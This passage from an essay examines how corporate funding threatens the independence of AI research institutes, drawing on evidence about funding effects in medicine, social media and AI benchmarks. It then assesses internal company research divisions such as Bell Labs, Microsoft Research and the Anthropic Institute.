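# Independence in corporate-funded AI research institutes: what separate legal identity, charters and editorial guarantees provide

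## What independence from a funder means

Corporate-funded AI research institutes study artificial intelligence, its effects or its dangers with money from the companies that build and sell it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has its own economic research team, works with outside economists, and brings academics onto the team part-time as "economists in residence". AI companies also make grants to universities and think tanks, and let outside groups test their models, though most testing still happens in-house. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about the safety of new models, and classed 68% of them as internal. Some of the outside evaluators took money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

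An old problem with corporate research funding is that the company paying for the research may lose money if it turns out a certain way. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares technology companies with the makers of tobacco, asbestos and oil, and says the problem is worse in technology because the companies also generate and control the data that anyone else would need to check their claims.

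A funder is any company, foundation, government or person whose money or resources keep a research body running. A research body is independent of a funder if it can choose a question the funder would rather leave alone, reach a conclusion that harms the funder, publish that conclusion, and survive. Survival matters because an institute that loses its budget after publishing one damaging study was able to act independently only once, and researchers at other institutes will have noticed what happened to it.

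Because the definition concerns an ability, a track record is limited evidence of independence. A body that has published only favourable findings may have looked hard and found good news, and a critical paper may have come out because the company chose to allow it. It makes more sense to look at who pays, who hires and who can refuse.

Independence is always from a particular party. The auditing standards of GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, require auditors to be independent of the party they examine, which need not be the party that ordered the audit. When a legislature orders an audit of an agency, for example, the two are different bodies. In corporate AI research, the company that commissions the work is often also the company being examined. An institute that refuses all company money may still depend heavily on one foundation.

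### Accuracy, neutrality, transparency and appearance

A study can be correct and still reflect a funder's influence. Meta has published work finding that Facebook helps people grieve, improves longevity and gets voters to the polls. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may well be true but object that the set is incomplete. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, a paper on health research, traces the sponsor's influence partly to how researchers frame the question and how fully they report the answer. Both can go wrong even when a study's methods are sound. Independent researchers also make mistakes.

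Independence also differs from neutrality. GAO treats an auditor's political or ideological convictions as one kind of threat and outside pressure as another. Someone who has spent years arguing that Google is a monopoly is not neutral about Google but may be independent of it. An economist on Google's payroll can be even-handed about the company without being independent of it.

Transparency lets readers know who paid for research, but it doesn't stop the funder from influencing the work. The research group Epoch AI, on its *Support us* page, lists paid engagements for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including work on a mathematics benchmark, so readers can discount its results accordingly. Disclosure can even increase bias. In the National Academies' workshop record *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the researcher Sah reports that disclosing a conflict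 makes advice more biased in fields where people expect self-interest, such as finance, but less biased in medicine, where the norm is to put the patient first. Sah studied people giving advice rather than writing papers, so how far these findings apply to research is a guess.

The appearance of independence is the hardest of the four to separate from the others. GAO asks for both "independence of mind", meaning that nothing compromises the auditor's judgement, and "independence in appearance", meaning that a reasonable and informed outsider would see no cause for doubt. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) goes further by treating independence as ultimately a matter of what such an outsider would perceive. The essay borrows a test from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models: would a reasonable person trust the assessment materially less if METR published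 its staff's conflicts of interest in full?

This view is partly right, since nobody can inspect a researcher's state of mind, and an institute that the public disbelieves is not much use. But Bak-Coleman also suspects that AI evaluators have "manufactured the appearance of independence", and that charge only makes sense if independence is more than its appearance. An outsider's verdict is better understood as evidence about independence, and it is only as good as the facts the outsider has. Appearance is also more fragile than independence itself. One unwise sentence in a leaked email can ruin a think tank's credibility, according to LSE's *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (2017), even if no finding changed.

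### Six channels of influence

A channel of influence is a way in which a funder can affect research. There are six that matter for AI companies:

1. Money: the funder can cut a grant, delay it or decline to renew it, or leave the researchers worrying that it might.
2. Appointments and dismissals: whoever picks the directors and staff can choose people unlikely to cause trouble and remove the ones who do.
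3. Choice of questions: the funder can pay for some topics and leave others without a budget.
4. Publication: the funder can read drafts, hold them up, take passages out or refuse permission to publish.
5. Access to models and data: the company decides who may see its usage records and unreleased models, and can change its mind.
6. Staff interests: researchers may own shares in the company, or hope to work there, and go easy on it without anyone asking them to.

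Most of these appear in some form in GAO's examples of threats to auditors' independence, which include interference over pay and promotion, limits on the scope of the work, and the prospect of being replaced for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. None of them requires an explicit instruction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, requires that an auditor's payment not depend on the results, but says this is not enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report.

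The definition of independence does not cover one kind of influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds only scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. Each of those scientists may be completely free, but the published literature still shifts in the company's favor because other scientists have less money and publish less.

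### The bodies compared

An internal research division is a team inside the company with no separate legal existence, such as the Anthropic Institute at the AI company Anthropic. Such a team usually sees more than any outsider, but the company can reassign or dissolve it. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts internal audit teams below its threshold for independence even when they have some distance from the product teams. On the other hand, *Independent evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that firms often keep internal evaluations private and that pressure to disclose them may make the self-examination less rigorous. The prospect of disclosure may also lead a team to write more careful notes. NTIA still judges self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient.

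A separately incorporated institute can own assets, sign contracts and employ people in its own name, as RAND, Brookings and the Santa Fe Institute do. Separate incorporation does not determine who controls the institute, meaning who can choose or remove its directors or change its rules.

A university centre is part of a larger institution that employs its staff and has other income. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence set out to raise money from five kinds of source, including federal grants and corporate philanthropy, to avoid depending on any one of them, according to its *On Independence and Influence* (2019).

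A pooled fund collects money from several contributors and makes the grants itself, so a researcher doesn't have to negotiate with any single contributor. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, plays a similar role in philanthropy. In the first half of 2026 it made five grants to strengthen the testing of AI models and the institutions that rely on it. A fund that AI companies paid into would work in much the same way, but it would raise the added question of who appoints the people who choose the grants.

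A third-party evaluator, such as METR, is an outside organisation that tests a company's systems or safety practices. The company normally decides whether to give the evaluator access, and does so under an individually negotiated, confidential contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that sometimes even the evaluator's name stays secret.

### A test case: the wage study

Suppose economists whose salaries come from an AI company correctly find that its main product lowers the wages of a large group of workers, such as customer-support staff. At how many points could the company have stopped, delayed or softened the finding?

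The company could have kept its economists from studying wages by asking them to study productivity, a perfectly good subject. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. Something similar may be happening in AI. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that companies concentrate their safety research on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and pay less attention to problems that arise in use, a category that includes wages.

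If the economists can still pursue the question, they need data on which employers bought the product, when, and for which tasks. The company can refuse to share it or take a long time to do so. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years. Several papers had appeared before it emerged that the data lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate. Even an unintended two-year delay would be a problem for the wage study, because two years is a long time for a product on the market.

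Design choices also affect what a study finds. A three-month study will miss a fall in pay that takes three years, and an average over all employees will hide a loss among the support staff. The standard of proof can also vary. Researchers commonly report a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as large if there were no real effect, and call the result significant when p is below 0.05. Meta's internal researchers accepted p below 0.1 when they measured benefits to well-being. When Meta and outside academics studied the 2020 US election, they found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with p = 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised p to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. The correction is respectable practice and doesn't by itself prove anything about motive, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the looser standard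 applied to benefits and the stricter one to possible harms. Meta also had to approve every experimental design in the election project, which the project's independent rapporteur called "independence by permission".

Next the draft goes to the company for prior review, which is the funder's right to see a text before publication. A lawyer changes "lowers wages" to "is associated with changing patterns of pay". A chapter on new kinds of jobs moves to the front. The company declares the adoption figures a trade secret and removes the one table that made the result convincing, though the remaining paper contains no false sentences.

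A funder can also keep a paper from being published. Researchers at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. WIRED, in a report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, cited four people who said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible damage to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economics team. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. The four sources are anonymous, and they describe reluctance to publish, which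 is much harder to prove than a refusal.

An institute is still exposed to pressure from its funder after it publishes. In 2017 the think tank New America, a nonprofit separate from its funders, parted with Barry Lynn and Lynn's entire Open Markets team, nearly ten full-time employees plus unpaid fellows. Hackett's *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (2017) reports that New America had received millions of dollars from Google and from Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company. Lynn had published a piece praising the European Union for fining Google, and Schmidt had complained about it to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017) quotes an email in which Slaughter urged Lynn to think about "how you are imperiling funding for others".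 Farrell's *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* records that Slaughter and Schmidt both denied that Schmidt's displeasure had anything to do with the decision. Whatever the true reason, the email shows that Slaughter weighed one team's output against everyone else's budget without Google having to ask her to.

The company can also fund other researchers to study different causes of falling pay, such as offshoring or interest rates, without interfering with the economists or their paper. Coca-Cola funded research on sedentary lifestyles and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Such work can be sound and even important, but it draws attention away from the sponsor's product.

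### Promises and enforceable rights

At every one of these points, the company could have promised in advance not to interfere. The value of that promise depends on who can enforce it, against whom, and at what cost. If only the company can enforce it, the company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. An enforceable right lets someone else hold the company to its promise, usually through a court or a regulator.

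Stanford HAI declares that it "maintains complete intellectual and operational independence" and that no outside entity sets its research agenda. Even if sincere, the declaration names nobody who could enforce it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight groups in October 2026, urging the company to keep its promise to allow in third-party safety monitors. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the stated reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". On either account, the researchers could only urge OpenAI to keep its promise, since a public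 commitment of this sort does not ordinarily give a former employee grounds to sue.

Urbis' *What does independent research mean* points out that most Australian universities, by contrast, uphold intellectual freedom in their enterprise agreements with staff. These agreements are binding, so if the university punished an academic for the wage study, the academic would have a legal claim against it. But the AI company never signed the agreement, so it could still withhold its data and let the grant lapse.

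A contract between the company and an institute binds the company directly, so if it includes a right to publish, the institute can sue to enforce it. An individual economist usually cannot, because they have no contract with the company. The right therefore depends on the willingness of the institute's directors to enforce it. They would have to pay lawyers to fight their own funder, possibly for years, while the finding became dated.

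The strongest protections GAO describes are for government auditors and are set by a constitution or a statute. They bar the audited agency from abolishing the audit office or interfering with its findings or the scope or timing of its work. If the head of the audit office is removed, the legislature must be told of the removal and the reasons for it. An institute could copy some of these protections into its contracts or its charter, the founding documents that fix its purpose and its governors, but it would have no legislature to back them. A right to publish also doesn't guarantee another grant, so the economists could win in court, publish the wage study in full, and still lose their institute when the funding agreement runs out.

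## How funding changes research findings: the measured effects

Medicine has the best evidence on how much a funder's money changes research findings. Drug trials in the same field tend to be similar, and most reports declare who paid, so analysts can sort trials by funder and compare the outcomes, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. A 2017 review of such comparisons covered more than 8,000 trials. If sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies do, the difference is called a funding effect. The difference doesn't by itself show what caused it.

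### Industry-sponsored trials in medicine

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, covers 75 papers comparing sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the rest to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first result and low for the second. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from the rest.

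Sloppier work in the sponsored studies does not explain the difference. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well when the reviewers checked how trials assigned patients to treatments, whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether any outcomes were left out. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment.

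A reader who grades each study with a standard checklist will therefore give the sponsored ones equal or better marks, but the gap in findings will remain. The checklist covers how a team carried out its study, but not why the company chose a particular rival drug for the comparison or how many similar studies it never published.

Food research shows a similar pattern, though the numbers are smaller. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer paid for the study than when industry paid nothing. Of the 35 studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 funded solely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

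### How sound studies add up to a biased literature

A company can tilt the evidence without anyone altering a finding, by choosing which questions and methods to pay for before a study begins. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that these drugs were safe and effective, and many of them became prominent in the field as a result.

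Trial designers next choose what to compare the product with and how to measure success. Almost any drug looks better against a placebo or a weak rival than against the best available treatment. *Industry funding by itself is not a reason for rating down studies* names weak comparators as one design feature that favours sponsors. Composite outcomes, which combine several events into one measure, are another, because a drug that prevents only the minor events can still score well.

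Technology companies have similar choices when they design studies. When Twitter, now X, studied whether crowd-sourced fact-checks slow the spread of misinformation, it measured the drop in engagement only after a fact-check had appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that most of the sharing had already happened by then, and that engagement with any post falls over time anyway.

For AI products, the setting of the study may matter most. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI coding assistants, measuring productivity gains in standard deviations so that studies with different outcomes could be combined. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies, which could not be distinguished from zero, and 0.01 in open-source projects. A company could therefore get a more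 impressive figure by commissioning a laboratory experiment, even if the experiment was conducted honestly.

Selective publication happens after the results are in, and it can bias a literature even when every study in it is honest. Suppose an AI tool lowers the wages of customer-support staff by 2%, and ten teams at the company that makes it each measure the effect properly. Wages also change for other reasons, so the teams' estimates vary: −8%, −6%, −5%, −4%, −3%, −1%, 0%, +1%, +2% and +4%. Their average is −2%, which matches the true effect.

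The company now approves only the four papers that show no fall in wages. Their average is +1.75%, so the published evidence suggests that the tool raises wages slightly. A referee could check all four papers and find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from leaving out the other six, which the referee never sees. Outside researchers can only partly correct this bias. If they publish three studies that average −2%, the seven published studies together average about +0.1%, and a careful reviewer would conclude that the tool has no effect on wages.

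Selective publication is hard to detect without a company's internal records. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once. The company had acted in response to a surge of hate speech during protests in 2020, and the surge subsided on other platforms too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. They suspect that earlier attempts gave poor results and went unpublished, but they cannot check.

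Lastly, authors can interpret their results generously. The Cochrane reviewers found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). For instance, a study that finds "no significant effect on wages" may be described in a press release as showing that the product doesn't affect wages, when the study was too small to tell.

### Do companies just fund better products?

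The main objection is that companies pay for trials of products they have reason to think will work. If the sponsored drugs are better, sponsored trials should have more favorable results, and the gap that Cochrane found would not be evidence of bias.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared antidepressant and antipsychotic trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve of them. Effexor did better in one of the three trials with other funding. The two drugs were the same in every trial, so the quality of the product can't explain the difference.

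Oostrom repeated the comparison across 509 published trials. A drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same competitor without the manufacturer. Companies did test better drugs than other funders did, and they also picked weaker competitors, but the 49% excludes the effect of both differences.

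Most of the remaining effect seems to come from selective publication. Trial length, dose and patient type explained only about 4% of it, with a very wide margin of error. Oostrom took 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in the data. If the data include one in four of the trials that researchers ran, and the missing ones resemble the unpublished trials that Oostrom could find, selective publication accounts for about 90% of the effect. A more cautious assumption gives about 50%. Oostrom treats these figures as rough estimates.

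The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials publicly before enrolling patients. Other rules changed around the same time, so preregistration may not be the only cause.

Preregistration would probably do less for technology research, where the company also runs the platform researchers are studying. The academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 US election preregistered their studies. It later emerged that Meta had made 63 temporary changes that reduced harmful content during the study period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters on factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. A company can also look at its own data before deciding whether to invite academics to register a study.

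Oostrom's results are also relevant to research that one company funds about another. The sponsorship effect was 39% when company-sponsored trials were compared with trials that no company had sponsored. It was 83% when industry trials were compared only with each other, because rival companies often wanted opposite results. If AI companies behave like drug companies, a test that one developer pays for is poor evidence about a competitor's model.

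None of this shows that any particular sponsored paper is biased. In Oostrom's data, sponsorship raised a drug's chance of doing significantly better than the others in its trial by about 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 24%. On those figures, most of the significant results for sponsored drugs would have been significant without sponsorship. Discounting a body of sponsored research makes sense, but the funding source alone is a weak reason to reject a single well-run study.

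### Industry ties in social media research

To repeat the Cochrane comparison for technology research, someone would have to know which studies the companies funded, but published social media studies often omit this information.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years. Of the 295 papers, 49% had such a tie, but only 20% had one that readers could find in the text. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

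Editors and reviewers often had industry ties as well. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers for which the team could identify an academic editor, and the papers disclosed none of these ties. Among the few reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had ties. The team estimates from this that at most one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate depends heavily on 82 reviewers, who may not be typical.

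The definition of a tie is also broad. A paper about X counts if one of its authors recently wrote something with a Microsoft employee, which might not sway anyone. But the method misses shareholdings, consulting and unrestricted gifts. When the team checked editors' CVs against public records, it found only 14% of the company-funded years in those records.

The study found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves shape what spreads. Company money may have drawn attention away from the product and towards its users, or the companies may have supported people who were already interested in users. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also did not test whether authors with ties reach conclusions more favourable to the companies, so it did not measure a funding effect.

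In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) strongly dispute a claim that recent studies gave industry partners control over how variables were coded. They agree, though, that companies have too much power over access to data.

### AI research and benchmarks

Studies of AI research have also mostly counted ties to industry. The best-known early example, Abdalla and Abdalla's "Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), compared big technology companies with big tobacco and found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies. Ahmed and colleagues (2023) documented industry's growing presence in AI research as a whole.

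*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) measured funding directly from the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This could mean that company money brings papers more attention, or that companies fund strong researchers and give them better computers.

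Data on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, come closer to measuring an effect on findings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Developers also left out more of the settings needed to repeat the test. Different settings can produce different scores without any bias, and these figures don't show whether developers' scores were higher.

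There is at least one clear case of selection. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives a formula for how much a developer gains by reporting only the best of N attempts. If the variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the expected top score is roughly

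μ + σ√(2 ln N),

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. For 27 variants this comes to 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The formula runs high when N is small, and for normally distributed scores the true figure is about 2.0, which is still a large bonus for a model that is no better than the other 26. It is the wage example again, with one result published and 26 left out.

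It's less clear that this distorts benchmark scores in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the capabilities of AI models twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results and once from benchmarks on which they had not. If developers were gaming or cherry-picking the benchmarks they publicise, their models should have looked better on the first set, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the first set included every benchmark on which any leading developer had ever reported a score, so the comparison could easily miss one company making one model look better than it is.

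No published study appears to have measured the effect of funding on research about AI products, as Cochrane did for drugs. Maier and colleagues tested whether six features of the coding studies, including the setting, the programming language and the participants' experience, explained the studies' results, but funding was not one of the six. Bak-Coleman maps who funds and employs AI evaluators and asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the tobacco industry, linking to a statement on the tobacco-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The essay does not measure any effect on the evaluators' results. The size of the funding effect in AI research is unknown, and the medical figures are at best a rough guide to it.

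### Do safeguards reduce the effect?

If funding distorts findings through the funder's influence over a study, rather than through the money itself, safeguards that keep the funder at a distance should help. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this. Lundh, who led the Cochrane review, co-wrote it. The paper comb ​ines eight earlier studies, covering 2,725 trials, and uses a ratio that falls below 1 when the commercially funded trials show larger benefits.

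Some of the eight studies compared commercial with non-commercial funding. Their ratio was 1.06, with an interval that included 1, so there was no sign that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit. Others looked at the risk that the funder had influenced the trial. Their ratio was 0.88, meaning that high-risk trials exaggerated the benefit by about 12%. This suggests that a company can pay for research without distorting it if it stays out of the design, analysis and reporting.

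The result is fragile, however, because it compares one group of studies with another, and the researchers ask for confirmation. A larger project with several of the same people has since reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 for commercial funding in general. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, bases that figure on only about a fifth of the project's data, but if it holds up, commercial funding may affect findings even when the funder stays out of the research.

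*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders. They favoured the sponsor in 91% of trials with an industry author and 79% of those without one. Making the full protocol available made no detectable difference. Companies may prefer to fund a trial alone when they are already confident of the result, so shared funding may not be what lowered the figure.

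Better evidence is lacking partly because research with strong protections is rare. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, studied 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Only one trial had academics enter the data without the sponsor or its contractor taking part. Just 12 trials from the same two years had industry funding but seemed to be independently run.

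No study appears to have compared sponsored research with and without safeguards an institute might adopt, such as a charter, a separate board or a contractual right to publish. There is decent evidence that a funder's influence can distort findings, but no estimate of how much of that distortion any of these safeguards would remove.

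## Research divisions inside companies

Suppose the economists in the wage study are ordinary employees of the AI company. US copyright law treats an employer as the author of whatever its staff write as part of their jobs, so the company owns the paper. It also owns the data and code, and it can refuse permission to publish without giving a reason. If the economists resign in protest, the company keeps the paper and their non-disclosure agreements still bind them.

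The company can also dismiss its researchers. Most American employment is "at will", so either side can end it at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to a manager. Since January 2026 the state's AI safety law, SB 53, has also protected some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. But selling a product that lowers wages is legal, and neither law gives anyone a right to publish a paper.

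Companies can add their own protections, though it may be unclear how much these protect staff. Anthropic has a policy for staff who believe it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. The staff policy describes raising such a concern internally as legally protected. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, noted that this statement could have several legal bases and planned to find out which applied. The staff policy would probably not cover a complaint about a suppressed wage study.

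Employers also have a legal reason to check their researchers' papers, which outside funders largely lack. In a US court, what employees write about their work can serve as evidence against the company, much as if the company had written it. A company therefore risks more when an employee writes that its product may infringe copyright than when a professor does. Companies can also check personal writing. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) explains moving from a foundation to Anthropic and mentions that the company's communications staff saw the essay before publication, although it gave only Carlsmith's own views.

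Finally, the company can close the team. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. OpenAI was moving the staff to other teams, so the remaining researchers kept their jobs but no longer had a team dedicated to those questions. The team's head, Miles Brundage, was leaving and expected to be able to publish more freely at a nonprofit.

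### Bell Labs and Microsoft Research

Some company researchers have still had a great deal of freedom. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor in 1947 and Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication in 1948, and its scientists published widely. It was technically a separate corporation, but AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary owned all the shares.

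AT&T could afford this because it had a telephone monopoly. The local telephone companies paid part of their revenue towards research, and regulators let them recover the cost from customers. A 1956 settlement with the US government required AT&T to license its patents to other companies, which gave it less reason to keep discoveries to itself.

AT&T was less tolerant of research that threatened the telephone business. In the 1930s the Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman built a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark describes in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993) how AT&T held the technology back because its managers feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded.

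Microsoft Research, founded in 1991, depended on management policy and on profits from Windows and Office. Its first head, Rick Rashid, ran it much like a university department, and researchers chose many of their own problems and published openly. In 2014 Microsoft closed the division's well-regarded Silicon Valley laboratory during company-wide layoffs. Management had changed its priorities, and the researchers had no say in the decision. No research finding seems to have provoked the closure.

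Most people at these two laboratories worked on subjects such as semiconductors or distributed computing, where a surprising result was unlikely to embarrass the company. Researchers who study the social effects of their employer's main product are in Hickman's position much more often, so Bell Labs' good record is weak evidence about how an AI company will treat its economists.

### The Anthropic Institute

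Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026. The Institute is part of the company, although its name suggests a separate organisation. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that it had about 30 staff, drawn from three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests how capable and dangerous models can be, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks its effects on jobs and the economy. In its launch statement, Anthropic promised that the Institute would draw on information that only AI developers have, "reporting candidly" on what it learned.

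Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders and previously its head of public policy, runs the Institute. In an interview for The Verge, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, Field asked Clark what would happen if the research made the company look bad. Clark replied that the founders have "similar values" about public disclosure, and that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public purpose alongside profit. He and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also agreed the week before that transparency was important even when it caused public relations problems.

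This may all be sincere, but it only describes what the people in charge intend. Public benefit status allows but does not require Anthropic to publish a damaging study. An understanding between two executives lasts as long as both stay and keep agreeing, and an economist at the Institute couldn't enforce it.

Clark also made a commercial argument: "People tend to buy trust." On this view, Anthropic's safety research pays for itself because businesses prefer a supplier that looks for problems and reports them. That is a reason to expect some candour, especially about flaws Anthropic can fix. The argument is less convincing for findings that would only lead customers to buy less, such as a finding that people who rely on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, get worse at their jobs.

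The Institute has no fixed share of Anthropic's computing power. Apart from what it sets aside for the initial training of its most advanced models, the company allocates computing power week by week according to "what seems most important". Clark told Field that this was unlikely to cause conflicts. But the Institute plans to use Claude to conduct large-scale interviews with users, and high demand for the commercial products could delay this work without anyone deciding to suppress it.

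Having a founder in charge gives the Institute a powerful defender. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in control indefinitely through a special class of share. That would make Clark harder for management to overrule than most heads of research. But a founder also has more to lose than most employees if a study damages the company, and Clark's successor may not have the same influence.

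Some of the Institute's staff have protection from outside Anthropic. Anton Korinek, who leads a project on how AI could change the economy, is on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia and could presumably return to it after a dispute. Most of the Institute's staff came from Anthropic's teams and may not have that option.

The research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published in May covers the economy, security threats, the use of AI in everyday life, and AI's role in developing better AI. Some of its questions are uncomfortable, such as how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior work they used to learn from. In the agenda, Anthropic says that the Institute will publish its findings, but not who decides when a paper is ready or what happens if another department objects. Anthropic calls the document a "living agenda" and expects to revise it.

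Anthropic wrote the agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company focused on humanity's long-term interests. The company expects the Institute's work to inform the Trust's decisions. This could give researchers a second audience for a finding that management dislikes, but it doesn't give them a way to publish it.

As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a charter or publication policy for the Institute. It does not seem to have reorganised the Institute either, although the company's *Research* page still lists the three original teams separately.

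Anthropic has put such a promise in writing for outsiders. In spring 2026 it let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR run their own studies of how people use Claude. Its contract let it review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people misuse the model, confidential business information, and accuracy. Anthropic adds in an appendix that the partners may publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. It could interpret "accuracy" broadly in a dispute over a wage estimate, for example, but the outside researchers could at least cite the contract. Anthropic has published no equivalent promise to its own staff.

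### Google's "sensitive topics" review

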